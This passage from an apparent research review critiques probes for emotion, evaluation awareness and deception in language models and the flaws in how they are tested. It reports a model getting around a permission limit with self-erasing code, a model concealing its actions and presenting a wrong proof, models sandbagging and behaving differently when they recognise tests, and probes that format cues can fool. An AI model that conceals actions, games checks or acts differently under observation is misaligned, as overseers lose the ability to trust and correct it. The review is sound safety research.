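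Keeman infers that models have two separate mechanisms, one that detects emotional significance and another that assigns a category. But a single mechanism would produce the same results if detection were the easier task. Telling intense grief from a routine scene is about as easy as detection can be, and a score of 1.000 could hide a small effect of leaving out emotion words. With milder scenes, detection scores might fall too. The two sets of texts also differ in more than emotion words, because the crowdsourced texts have no control for topic and the probes could have classified some of them by topic. Adding emotion words to the same vignettes would isolate what the words contribute.

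The causal evidence for two mechanisms is also hard to interpret. Keeman copied activations from texts with emotion words into runs on vignettes with a different emotion, and reports success in all 17 pairs, where success means that the model's answer shifted towards the emotion of the source text. By that definition, the specific emotion carried over. This contradicts the proposed explanation, that the copied activations carry only a general signal of emotional significance, which helps the model name the vignette's own emotion.

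Text that never names an emotion can still contain words that hint at one. A follow-up, *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026), expanded the collection to 192 vignettes and paired each with a neutral version of the same scene. In one vignette, a father discovers that his daughter's college fund is empty and finds his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. In the neutral version, the fund has grown, and the brother merely co-signed the original account. A standard sentiment tool that scores words from a list still rated the emotional versions as more negative. Judging by the paper's test statistic, a random emotional vignette got a more negative score than a random neutral one about 69% of the time. None of the strongly rated words, which included "death" and "died", named an emotion.

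A ready-made word list is also a weaker baseline than the trained classifiers in the sycophancy study. A TF-IDF classifier trained on the vignettes could learn that "withdrawal" or "died" is typical of the emotional versions. The probes' success in early layers makes a vocabulary-based explanation more plausible, because early layers in Sonnet 4.5 mostly reflected the words at hand. Keeman did show that the probe in the instruction-tuned 1B Llama doesn't simply respond to rich description, since it classified none of 24 vivid scenes without human stakes, such as the operation of a printing press, as emotional. The vignettes are therefore evidence that the probes don't just detect emotion words, but the probes could still be detecting the vocabulary of emotional situations.

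### Measuring paraphrase invariance

Paraphrases approach the same problem from the other side. According to *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), the activations of two paraphrases have little similarity in early layers and become more alike deeper in the model. For a single direction, researchers can summarise the result as paraphrase invariance, the share of the score's variance that lies between meanings rather than between wordings. With n wordings of each item,

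between = n × the sum, over items, of (item's mean score − overall mean)²

within = the sum, over all wordings, of (score − its item's mean)²

paraphrase invariance = between / (between + within)

The table shows invented scores on two "desperate" vectors, A and B, for three items with two wordings each.

| Item | Wording | Vector A | Vector B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eviction | "The bailiffs come tomorrow and we have nowhere to go." | 9 | 9 |
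| Eviction | "By tomorrow night they'll have put us out on the street." | 7 | 3 |
| Late train | "My train is an hour late." | 5 | 8 |
| Late train | "I'm stuck at the station for another hour." | 3 | 0 |
| Boiling an egg | "How long should I boil an egg?" | 1 | 5 |
| Boiling an egg | "What's the right cooking time for eggs?" | −1 | −1 |

Both vectors have an overall mean of 4. The item means for vector A are 8, 4 and 0, so the variation between items is 2 × (16 + 0 + 16) = 64. Each score is 1 away from its item's mean, so the variation within items is 6, and vector A's paraphrase invariance is 64/70, or 0.91. Vector B has item means of 6, 4 and 2. Its variation is 16 between items and 68 within them, so its paraphrase invariance is 16/84, or 0.19.

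With so few items, the item means would differ by chance even if the scores were random noise, and the expected share would be 0.40. Vector B's share is below that. Correcting for chance gives 0.88 for vector A and 0 for vector B. The correction uses variance components, which Noël (2026) applies to probe scores in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*. The method comes from generalizability theory, which treats each choice in how something is measured as a possible source of variance.

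A high share also limits how much of a score difference wording can explain. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) makes this argument for another kind of readout, splitting a score into a term for meaning and a term for form (here, wording). If form never moves a score by more than ε, it can explain at most 2ε of the difference between two texts. In vector A, ε is 1, so wording could explain at most 2 of the 8 points between the eviction and the egg. This limit holds only for wordings like those the researchers tried.

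The paraphrases have to differ enough in wording to be a real test. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports a variance of 4,223.64 between correct and incorrect answers and 242.80 between rewordings of an answer, which would put correctness's share of the combined variance at about 0.95. But the rewordings only added openings such as "To be precise" to an otherwise unchanged answer. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) tested an honesty direction on questions that were themselves reworded. In five models, the AUROC fell from at least 0.9997 to between 0.52 and 0.59. Replacing individual words lowered the AUROC about as much as restructuring the questions or translating them into another language and back. If the direction were tied to phrasing, larger changes in phrasing should have lowered it more, so part of the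 drop may have another cause.

Paraphrase invariance doesn't exclude every kind of word detector. Synonyms have similar static embeddings, so a score that averaged the embeddings of a text's words would stay fairly stable under rewording. It would also separate evictions from eggs, but it would probably fail the Tylenol pair, where only a digit changes. A detector for large numbers passes the Tylenol pair but fails when a paraphrase turns "8,000 mg" into "eight grams". Researchers can exclude both detectors by paraphrasing each side of a minimal pair.

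Researchers shouldn't simply compare how far each control moves the activations. *How Language Models Compress and Compare* (2026) found that rewrites that kept the meaning sometimes shifted its measures more than edits that changed the meaning. A rewrite can replace most of the tokens, while the texts in a minimal pair differ by only one or two, so the larger shift needn't reflect the more important difference.

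### When a rewording changes the tone

Emotion makes it harder to say which texts have the same meaning. "I'm being evicted on Friday and I don't know what to do" and "Fun fact, from Friday I live in my car" report much the same trouble, but the speakers seem to be in different states. If a "desperate" score is lower for the joking version, that reduces its paraphrase invariance, even though the score may correctly measure the speaker's state. If the score is supposed to measure how serious the trouble is, the difference is an error.

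Researchers therefore have to decide what a score should measure before they choose the paraphrases. If it should measure a speaker's state, they could have people rate how desperate each wording sounds and treat wordings as paraphrases only if their ratings are similar. They could also vary facts and tone separately, with several wordings of each combination, and report how much facts and tone each affect the score.

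An unusual style can also make a text harder for the model to process. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered true and false statements with typos, translations and the inverted word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and trained new probes on each altered version. Across ten models from four families, the probes became worse at separating true from false as the text became less like ordinary training text. Because the probes were new, the drop can't come from an old direction that no longer fits, so the activations themselves must have separated true from false less clearly. A "desperate" score that changes under an odd rewording might also change because the model is processing the text less well, rather than because the direction responds to particular words.

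### The choice of texts

Paraphrase invariance also depends on how different the items are. Suppose researchers replace the late train and the egg with two other emergencies. On vector A, the two wordings of one score 8 and 6, and those of the other score 10 and 8. The item means are now 8, 7 and 9, so the variation between items is only 4, while the variation within them is still 6. Invariance drops from 0.91 to 0.40, the level expected by chance, although the vector is exactly as sensitive to wording as before. A vector can therefore distinguish emergencies from recipes without being able to rank emergencies. The relevant texts for testing a monitor are the ones it has to tell apart.

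Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, measures how much a reading depends on such choices. The study examines how individual neurons in a small code model, OpenCoder-1.5B, respond to elements of the Python language. To test "for", one set of prompts uses the word to open a loop and another puts it elsewhere, such as in a comment or a string. Subtracting one reading from the other removes what the word alone contributes, much as a minimal pair does. Wilam generates the surrounding code from an explicit list of features, at the rates found in 253,398 real Python files, and generates it twice to see how much the reading changes by chance.

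Changing the mix of surrounding code, such as the share of nested loops, moved the readings by a median of 2.34 times this chance difference. The shift stayed within the chance difference for only 4 of 188 language elements, so the choice of contexts mattered more than which prompts happened to be drawn from them. These readings came from neurons and Python code, so the figure doesn't apply to emotion scores, but the same problem does. Researchers could likewise state how often each topic, tone and length occurs in their conversations, and check whether a different mix changes the result.

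### Emotions or situations

A score that changes with a text's meaning may measure a different part of that meaning than its name suggests. In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Hiranya Peiris argues that the emotion vectors may encode features of situations, such as how few options are left, how likely someone is to be watching, and whether the consequences can be undone. People describe such situations in emotional language, so a direction built from emotional stories would also encode the situations. The "desperate" vector might then represent an agent running out of options, and steering would work by changing the kind of situation the model represents.

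The keyword-free vignettes can't rule out this objection, because they convey emotion only through the situation. The Tylenol pair arguably supports it, since the "terrified" score rises even though nobody in the text expresses fear.

Peiris relies mainly on Anthropic's system card, or safety report, for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview. In one episode the model tried to prove something unprovable. Its "desperate" score rose during genuine attempts, fell when it settled on a trivial trick, and spiked when it doubted that the trick would work. Its "hopeful" and "satisfied" scores then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. Peiris interprets these changes as tracking the model's situation, which went from having no way forward to having one, and considers satisfaction with a wrong answer odd if the scores reflect emotion. But people are often relieved to have an answer, even a wrong one,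 so the episode fits both interpretations.

The steering results are more suggestive. Steering towards positive emotions made destructive actions more common, while steering towards negative emotions such as paranoia, or traits such as perfectionism, made the model more careful. It is easier to explain why an emotion and a trait have the same effect if both shift the model towards a situation that calls for caution.

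Sofroniew and colleagues grant that some confounds may remain in the vectors. Peiris thinks this understates the problem, because any method that starts from human emotion labels will also pick up whatever correlates with them. A defender of the emotional account could reply that different emotions lead to different misbehaviour, with excitement leading to destructive acts and desperation to cheating. Peiris anticipates this reply and objects that it makes the account hard to falsify. The situational account has much the same weakness, since almost any change in a score comes with some change in the situation.

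To decide between them, Peiris proposes applying the emotion vectors to two episodes in which Mythos Preview concealed its actions. In one, it got around a permission limit with code that erased itself, and in the other, it widened a confidence interval to avoid looking suspicious. Anthropic's report analyses both episodes with verbalizers and a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites activations as a sum of a few learned features. Features for concealment and strategic manipulation were active, but the report gives no emotion scores. If the emotion scores stayed flat while those features were active, the relevant representations would lie outside the emotion vectors. If the scores rose and fell with the features, the emotional account would hold.

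The test would show developers whether emotion scores can help detect concealment. It would be weaker evidence about what the vectors encode, because flat scores could also come from a model that has functional emotions but conceals things calmly, and a high "nervous" score could also mean that the vector represents being watched. Varying emotion and situation independently would be more informative. For example, a test could compare a calm tenant with a desperate one facing the same eviction, and also compare the same desperation across quite different circumstances.

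Keeman tested whether vignettes with the same emotion had similar activations across different topics. None of the 48 tests was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But with only four vignettes per emotion and topic, most tests had about a 20 to 40% chance of detecting an effect of the size observed, so the results are weak evidence either way.

### Meaning and disposition

Passing both controls shows only that an emotion score follows the meaning of the text. A separate language model that rated how desperate each situation is would probably pass them too, but we would learn nothing from its ratings about what Sonnet 4.5 is disposed to do.

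To tell whether the score at the colon reflects an understanding of the danger or a readiness to act on it, we need cases in which the model's behaviour changes while the meaning of the text stays the same. Harder minimal pairs wouldn't help, because changing the dose changes both the meaning of the message and what a good reply would be, so the score should differ under either explanation. Paraphrases don't help either, because a rewording that preserves the meaning will usually leave the model's disposition much the same.

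## Evaluation-awareness probes and the format of the prompt

Developers test a language model before release to learn how it will behave with real users, but a model that recognises a test might behave well during it and differently afterwards. Evaluation awareness is the ability to tell tests from ordinary use. Asking a model whether it is being tested is a poor way to measure this ability, because the question itself suggests a test. An activation readout, such as a probe, removes the need to ask. But test prompts often have a fixed layout, such as four lettered options, that users' messages lack, so a probe could tell the two apart by detecting only the format.

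### An early probe and its baselines

In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) looked for evaluation awareness in Llama-3.3-70B. They used pairs of short dialogues with the same question, such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?", answered yes in one and no in the other. They computed the direction in the usual way, as the difference between the mean activations at the two answers, and averaged the scores over each prompt's tokens.

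Nguyen and colleagues tested the probe on a part of the Situational Awareness Dataset that labels each prompt as testing or deployment. The probe's AUROC was 0.816, compared with 0.584 for ranking the same prompts by length, 0.598 for counting special characters, and 0.517 for a random direction. They conclude that it had learned meaningful features of evaluation and wasn't just exploiting spurious correlations.

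Two surface features are too few to support that conclusion. Noël trained a text-only classifier on word counts from the same 400 prompts, and it scored 0.994, or 0.993 with no text shared between the training and test data. Length alone scored 0.595, so a weak length baseline is little evidence of how well word counts can separate the prompts. Word counts work well here because the testing half of the dataset consists of synthetic multiple-choice questions, while the deployment half consists of real user requests. Words such as "choices" and "would" are signs of the first group, and words such as "write" and "message" are signs of the second.

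The word counter was trained on this dataset's own labels, while the probe came from other prompts, so Noël doesn't claim that the word counter is better than the probe. But any direction sensitive to multiple-choice layout or to the source of a prompt will score well on this dataset, even if it has nothing to do with evaluation. Nguyen and colleagues saw signs of this when their probe classified some ordinary user requests as tests because they resembled benchmark problems. One such request was to find the three least common values in a list.

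They also checked whether the direction affects the model's behaviour. When they told the model to underperform on questions about hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the loss, whereas adding a sentence about deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. They suspect that the model doesn't use this representation when it underperforms.

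### Crossing context with format

Probes for evaluation awareness are usually trained to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages, so a prompt's purpose and format vary together. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) separates the two with a 2×2 design, in which evaluation and deployment prompts each appear in both benchmark and conversational format.

The benchmark questions came from MMLU, ARC and GSM8K, which test general knowledge, school science and arithmetic. The deployment prompts were opening messages from ShareGPT, a collection of real chats. DeepSeek-V3, another language model, rewrote suitable ShareGPT messages as multiple-choice questions or structured word problems. Devbunova took the conversational evaluation prompts from the first turn of each dialogue in MuTual, a benchmark for reasoning about conversations.

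ShareGPT messages were originally shorter than benchmark questions, with a median length of 113 characters, compared with 248. Devbunova therefore sorted the benchmark questions into 30 bands by length and drew the same number of ShareGPT messages from each band, which gave 1,076 prompts of each kind.

The standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and conversational ShareGPT messages, using the last-token activation in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe classified a prompt as an evaluation at layer 24. Results at the other reported layers were similar.

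| Purpose and format | Source | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation, benchmark | MMLU, ARC, GSM8K | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Evaluation, conversational | MuTual | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Deployment, conversational | ShareGPT | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Deployment, benchmark | ShareGPT, rewritten | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe evidently responds to the prompt's format. It classified almost every rewritten user request as an evaluation, and none of the conversational prompts from either source. Formal tone wasn't the cause, because the probe classified about 0% of the ShareGPT messages as evaluations when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote them in academic prose without a benchmark layout. Some of the multiple-choice rewrites had accidentally included an answer, and removing those answers raised the probe's error rate from 55–70% to about 94%.

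The 94.5% figure may not be an error rate, because the labels record where a request came from, but the model sees only the prompt. Most people would take a user's question about photosynthesis for an exam question if it were rewritten with four lettered options. If the model also infers from the layout that it is in a test, a probe that correctly detects this inference should flag the prompt. The experiment shows that the usual training data can't distinguish a probe for layout from a probe for the model's belief that it is in a test. Devbunova doesn't claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

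The 0% for conversational evaluation prompts is weaker evidence. A MuTual item tests reasoning because it asks about a whole dialogue. The first turn alone might be "Did you get the tickets for Saturday?" Neither a person nor a model could tell from that line that it came from a test, so a probe's failure to flag it is little evidence that the probe misses evaluation awareness.

### What the retrained probe may have learned

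Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, because its training data no longer linked evaluation with benchmark format. But the probe scored 100% on prompts that contain no sign of a test, which suggests that it may simply have learned to recognise MuTual, the source of all the conversational evaluation prompts. Recognising MuTual would have worked on the test prompts too, because they were a random fifth of the pool that also supplied the training prompts.

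A probe could have used length to tell the MuTual turns from the ShareGPT messages, because the MuTual turns were shorter and lengths were matched only between the two groups that the standard probe learned from. Among the benchmark-format prompts, it could have used signs of rewriting, since DeepSeek-V3 rewrote all the deployment prompts and none of the evaluation prompts. A probe that flagged only short lines of spoken dialogue and original benchmark questions could therefore reproduce the last column of the table without representing evaluation.

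The paper's one test on unseen datasets uses AdvBench and HarmBench, which contain harmful requests that researchers use to test whether models refuse. The retrained probe classified none of the 920 requests as evaluation. By the standard that makes a MuTual turn an evaluation prompt, it missed all of them. A real user might send a harmful request, but a question about Saturday's tickets looks even less like a test, and the probe flagged every prompt of that kind.

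Better held-out data would include conversational evaluation prompts from several benchmarks the probe has never seen, and chat messages of similar length from a new source. If the probe flagged 90% of the evaluation prompts and 5% of the chat messages, it would be detecting something about purpose that carries over to other datasets. Similar rates for both would indicate that it detects features specific to MuTual. A simpler check would use everyday dialogue from novels or film scripts, which the probe would wrongly flag as evaluation if it were detecting spoken dialogue. For the benchmark format, people or a different language model could rewrite the user requests to test whether the 7.2% depends on DeepSeek-V3's style.

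### The same prompts in other models

Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had open models themselves classify Devbunova's prompts. The best model reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the model in Devbunova's experiment, scored 0.491, compared with 0.644 on ordinary chat transcripts. Both it and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct classified nearly every benchmark-format prompt as an evaluation, so they were right on more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in that format and almost none of the deployment prompts.

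Devbunova's standard probe flagged rewritten user requests, and these answers show that the model also flagged them when asked. The probe may therefore have been a fair guide to what the model would conclude about a prompt, even though that conclusion was based on format. This agreement isn't conclusive, because a direct question might lead the model to consider a possibility it otherwise wouldn't.

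Nayan and colleagues also tested probes from ten Gemma models on the crossed prompts. At the best layer, the AUROC was between 0.63 and 0.75. This suggests at most a modest signal for purpose beyond format, because it is the highest value from up to 47 layers, and the average over layers was only 0.46 to 0.60. The unequal numbers of prompts in the four groups can also raise the AUROC. If 60% of evaluation prompts and 40% of deployment prompts had benchmark format, a perfect format detector with no information about purpose would reach 0.60. Calculating the AUROC separately within each format would prevent this.

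The researchers also rewrote prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset in several ways. The accuracy of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct fell from 57.5% to as low as 33.8%, while a trained probe kept an AUROC of at least 0.98. They infer that the rewriting disrupts the model's answer but not its internal representation, which they describe as format-invariant.

The rewrites in that test can't support the claim of format invariance. One adds instructions to answer in a particular data format, and the other two open by saying that the assistant is being tested. Each rewrite makes the same addition to every prompt, so the original difference between multiple-choice questions and user requests remains. A word counter that separates the original prompts almost perfectly would probably still separate them after these additions. A test of format invariance would have to change the multiple-choice layout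 itself.

The paper's title comes from a comparison of six measures across models, including the models' own judgements, probe scores and sensitivity to how harmful requests are framed. Only one of the 15 correlations between measures was significant. For example, the models' ability to classify chat transcripts correlated at −0.11 with the probe scores. The researchers conclude that evaluation awareness is at least three separate things.

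Unreliable measurement could produce the same pattern. Random error weakens a correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of measure 1 × reliability of measure 2)

Noël estimated the reliability of single-prompt probe scores at 0.012 to 0.263 in three model families. With reliability that low, the observed correlation would be only 0.11 to 0.51 even if the true correlation were 1 and the other measure were perfect. Nayan and colleagues' models differ more from one another than models of a single family do, so their scores may be more reliable. Still, a correlation near zero is weak evidence of separate capabilities until someone measures how repeatable each score is.

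### Scores that depend on the probe's own prompts

Noël's low estimates come from varying the text used to build a probe. The experiment paired each of six ways of telling a model it was being evaluated with each of six ways of telling it that it was deployed, which gave 36 directions per model. The task that followed was identical character for character, so only the framing differed.

Changing the framing alone reversed the conclusion about model size. In one evaluation framing, supervisors were watching a trial. Larger Qwen2.5 models scored higher when the contrasting text described an agent halfway through a real job (r = 0.94), but lower when it described a private everyday chat (r = −0.82). Each correlation uses only four models, but the slopes were similar when Noël recalculated them on separate halves of the test prompts. Two earlier studies had disagreed about whether evaluation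 awareness rises with size, and both of their results fall within the range of results from these 36 framings.

Only 0.8% of the variance in the scores came from consistent differences between models. Most of the rest came from how each model responded to each framing, so adding more test prompts would hardly help. Directions from the same framing but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different framings. A single label such as "evaluation awareness" can therefore refer to quite different directions.

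### What a random direction can't exclude

Many researchers compare a probe with random directions to check that its success isn't a general property of the activations. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* uses this control for a direction derived from 16 pairs of prompts that contrast talking to a real user with talking to an AI evaluator. In all six models, the direction distinguished WildChat messages from prompts in MASK, an honesty benchmark, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions stayed near 0.5, which the paper takes as confirmation that the separation is specific to evaluation awareness.

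Random directions have an average AUROC of 0.5 on any two datasets, however different, because each direction is as likely as its opposite, and reversing a direction turns an AUROC of 0.8 into 0.2. Only the spread around 0.5 shows how easily an arbitrary direction separates the datasets. On the Situational Awareness prompts, where Noël ignored the sign, random directions had an average AUROC of about 0.60 at a single layer.

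Even a small spread wouldn't rule out an effect of content. MASK prompts pressure a model to say something false. In one, a supermarket manager has instructions to blame a closure on the safety of the area rather than on money. WildChat consists of ordinary requests to a chatbot. The paper acknowledges that the datasets differ in topic, style and length.

For example, suppose the three entries of an activation represent being in a test, playing a role and the length of the prompt. The average is (1, 4, 2) for MASK and (1, 0, 1) for WildChat, so the two are equal on the first entry. If the probe's direction is (2, 1, 0), MASK scores 6 and WildChat scores 2. The whole difference comes from role-play, even though the direction gives it only a small weight. Random directions have positive weights on role-play as often as negative ones, so their average difference is zero. The control would therefore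 look perfect even though the probe's success had nothing to do with evaluation.

The paper argues that surface features are unlikely to dominate the direction because its 16 pairs match in topic, style and length. Matching the pairs is a good way to build a direction, but a feature can affect the readout without dominating the direction, as role-play did in the example with only a small weight.

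Results from one of the six models are a reason to suspect that the probe responds to the prompt's content. In Nemotron3-49B, with scores averaged over all tokens, the AUROC on MASK was about 0.3 from the middle layers onwards, so MASK prompts tended to score as more deployment-like than the WildChat messages. Two other benchmarks, GSM8K and TruthfulQA, had scored as more evaluation-like. A probe that measured evaluation should place all three benchmarks on the same side of WildChat, whereas one that measured topic or style could easily separate them.

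A stricter control keeps the probe's own prompts and removes only their consistent link to evaluation. Noël did this with a set of 204 matched pairs from an earlier study, by randomly swapping which member of each pair counted as evaluation:

control direction = (s₁d₁ + s₂d₂ + … + sₙdₙ) / n

where d is the difference between the activations of a pair and each s is randomly 1 or −1. The score was the largest distance of the AUROC from 0.5 at any layer. Across four models and two ways of formatting the prompts, these control directions reached 70 to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the control averaged 0.220 or 0.203 depending on the formatting.

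The control does so well partly because taking the best layer and ignoring the sign both inflate chance results. Its performance also shows that a high score on this dataset means little. Researchers could also build directions from equally well matched pairs about something else, such as talking to a lawyer or a child. If those directions separated MASK from WildChat as well as the evaluation direction does, the separation would not be evidence of evaluation awareness.

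### A model that marks apparent tests

All these datasets label prompts by source or framing, not by whether the model thought they were tests. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained a model to provide that label itself. (A model organism is a model that researchers give a property in order to study it.) They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on about 164,000 synthetic documents describing a fictional family of models that put a section sign in their answers whenever they believe they are being evaluated. Further training taught the model to keep the sign in its answers but stop discussing evaluation in its reasoning.

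The model's use of the sign depended strongly on the system prompt's description of the situation, not only on the question format. The model used the sign in 5.0% of its answers to HarmBench requests, but in 94.3% when the system prompt stated that this was an evaluation. Stating that it was not an evaluation reduced the rate to below 1% on all the datasets in that comparison, including MMLU, where it had been 99.7%.

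Without such a statement, the model relied mostly on cues typical of exam questions. It was more likely to use the sign on prompts that the original model had described as test questions (Kendall's τ = 0.42), but slightly less likely on prompts whose intent had seemed suspicious (τ = −0.09). The training may have strengthened this tendency, because for the later stage the researchers kept only benchmark prompts on which the model had used the sign and WildChat messages on which it had not. The sign is better evidence of what the model recognised than a dataset's name is, but it isn't a perfect record of what the model believed.

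Donnelly and colleagues built ten linear probes on the original model and tested whether the probes could predict the sign from the fine-tuned model's activations. The table compares the best probe with the direction from 16 pairs that *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also uses. The best probe was trained on passages of reasoning in which the original model did or didn't mention a test. Both readings are taken just before the model starts to reason.

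| Dataset | AUROC of the best probe | AUROC of the 16-pair direction |
|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 0.794 | 0.477 |
| BBH, a set of reasoning tasks | 0.850 | 0.931 |
| EvalAwareBench | 0.512 | 0.494 |
| Triggers | 0.527 | 0.443 |
| Median | 0.661 | 0.485 |

The four directions from contrasting prompts, including the one in the table, had median AUROCs between 0.45 and 0.56. The high values on BBH are weak evidence because its prompts begin with either "Answer" or "Make", and that first word alone predicts the sign with an AUROC of 0.973. Without BBH, the best probe's median would be 0.527 and the 16-pair direction's would be 0.477, both close to guessing.

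The WildChat test compares messages within a single dataset, so differences between datasets can't help the probe. The 16-pair direction did no better than chance on this test, although it had separated WildChat from MASK in six other models. This drop would be expected if the earlier success came largely from differences between the datasets. The best probe's score of 0.794 is more encouraging, but it could still come from user messages that look like exam questions.

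The probes may still measure evaluation awareness in the original model, despite the poor results. Fine-tuning may have changed how the model represents tests, and the probes weren't trained on the fine-tuned version. A probe that detects suspicion about a user's intent would also do badly here, because the sign mainly follows exam-like questions. Two methods that translate activations into words did about as well as the probes, with medians of 0.717 and 0.632.

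The 16-pair direction was much better for changing the sign than for predicting it. Steering towards evaluation raised the sign's rate on HarmBench from 5.0% to 40.8%, and steering towards deployment lowered it on TruthfulQA from 99.9% to 79.1%. Similarly, in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, probe scores hardly correlated with how strongly a model's output mentioned being in a test, yet steering towards evaluation made such mentions more common in several models.

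Steering a model towards evaluation can also, unexpectedly, make it behave less safely. In Nayan and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, steering at three layers towards evaluation made harmful requests succeed more often, and steering towards deployment made them succeed less often, with shifts of up to 7.5 percentage points. Random vectors of matching size had no such effect, so the direction clearly influences what the model does.

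## Deception probes: the topic of deception or the act

Researchers train deception probes to detect when a language model is misleading its user. A useful probe has to detect the act of deceiving, even in a reply as plain as "All the tests passed" when the tests failed, and it shouldn't flag a text just because it is about deception, such as a novel about a swindler. Researchers usually train these probes by keeping the reply the same and changing only the instruction before it. This removes the differences in layout and source that separated the evaluation-awareness datasets, but the probe can still learn to tell the instructions apart instead of detecting deception.

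### One statement under two instructions

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) describes the method, which comes from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025). A system prompt tells the model to pretend to be either "an honest person" or "a deceptive person" making statements about the world. After each prompt, the researchers insert the same reply, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth". They record the activation at every token of the reply except the last five, and train a logistic regression to predict from these activations which prompt the model was given.

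Because the replies are identical, the probe can't use their words, topic, style or length. A text classifier given only the reply would have an AUROC of exactly 0.5, while one given the whole conversation would reach 1 by detecting the word "deceptive". The probe therefore learns only from the difference between the two prompts, which reaches the reply's activations through attention.

The training data contain no act of deception, because the model doesn't choose the statement, and the statement is equally true after either prompt. Natarajan and colleagues say that dropping the last five tokens stops the probe from detecting whether the statement is true, but truth already can't predict the label, because the replies are identical after both prompts. The cut may instead help because a deceptive speaker could still be about to lie at "The blue whale is the", whereas the end of the sentence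 shows that no lie is coming. At the earlier point, the model might represent an intention to deceive, an expectation of how such a speaker would continue, or merely the fact that the prompt mentions deception.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues trained their probe on statements about whales and tested it in very different settings, such as a model concealing insider trading or deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations. Natarajan and colleagues report that its AUROC on such datasets was above 0.96, and Kumar (2026) cites 0.999 for Llama-3.3-70B in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*. This transfer is impressive, but Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe sometimes flagged completely honest replies. A high AUROC therefore means little unless we know which honest replies were included in the comparison.

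### The choice of honest replies

Suppose a probe gives these scores:

| Replies | Scores |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 0, 1, 2 |
| Honest replies about a trading loss | 5, 6, 7 |
| Deceptive replies about a trading loss | 6, 7, 8 |

The probe separates deceptive replies from ordinary chat with an AUROC of 1, and a threshold of 4 flags every deceptive reply and no ordinary chat. When the comparison is with honest replies about the same loss, the AUROC is 0.78, and the same threshold flags every honest reply. Most of the rise in the score comes from the topic. A false-alarm rate measured on ordinary chat is therefore weak evidence about the rate in conversations where someone has a reason to lie, which are the ones a monitor has to judge.

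Changing the comparison can greatly affect real probes too. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.3-70B and two Gemma models answer factual questions both as a helpful assistant and as one of 15 personas with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. At first, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so the prompt alone was enough to predict whether the answer was true. They then placed both answers after the persona prompt. The table gives the AUROC on Llama for their rebuilt versions of four published probes. The top row is the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues.

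| How the probe was trained | Each answer after its own prompt | Both answers after the persona prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Same statements, honest or dishonest instruction, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 |
| Nearly the same data, principal component analysis | 0.921 | 0.824 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" after an honest or deceptive instruction | 0.901 | 0.328 |
| Truthful or dishonest replies to the same prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 |

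The probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues fell below chance once the prompt no longer revealed the answer. The performance of the probe trained on different replies to the same prompt hardly changed, as expected, since it could not have learned to use the prompt. But training on contrasting instructions doesn't always cause such a drop. The probe that used principal component analysis was trained on almost the same data and still had an AUROC of 0.824.

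Using the persona prompt for both answers can also hide a probe's ability to detect falsehood. The model wrote the false answer under that prompt, but the researchers inserted the true one, so the true answer is unexpected and out of character. If a probe detects falsehood but also gives out-of-character replies a high deception score, the two effects can cancel and leave an AUROC near 0.5.

von Klinski and colleagues tested for the second effect with questions such as 7 + 6, to be answered in square brackets. The wrong answer, "[11]", follows the format, while the right answer, "(13)", breaks it. On this test, the probe from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had an AUROC of only 0.170, so it usually rated the right answer as the more deceptive one. The training data could explain this. The statements are true facts, which fit an instruction to be honest but go against an instruction to be dishonest.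 In training, "deceptive" therefore also meant "not doing as instructed".

The persona test is a limited test of deception because the researchers define a lie as any answer that contradicts what the default assistant would say. A model playing a flat-earther at the operator's request may state falsehoods without trying to deceive, so a deception probe that doesn't flag those falsehoods isn't necessarily wrong.

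### What the instruction pair determines

To find out which choices matter when building such a probe, Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B and later repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. An analysis of variance gave the share of the differences in AUROC that each choice explained:

| Choice | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of instructions | 70.6% | 71.0% |
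| Layer | 2.7% | 5.8% |
| Set of factual statements | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| Tokens used | 0.6% | 0.3% |

These shares depend on the options the researchers tried. On Gemma they compared only layers 20, 25 and 31, and including the first few layers would probably have raised the share for layer. The 57 pairs of instructions they wrote varied much more, covering forgery, white lies, bluffing and harmless behaviour such as joking.

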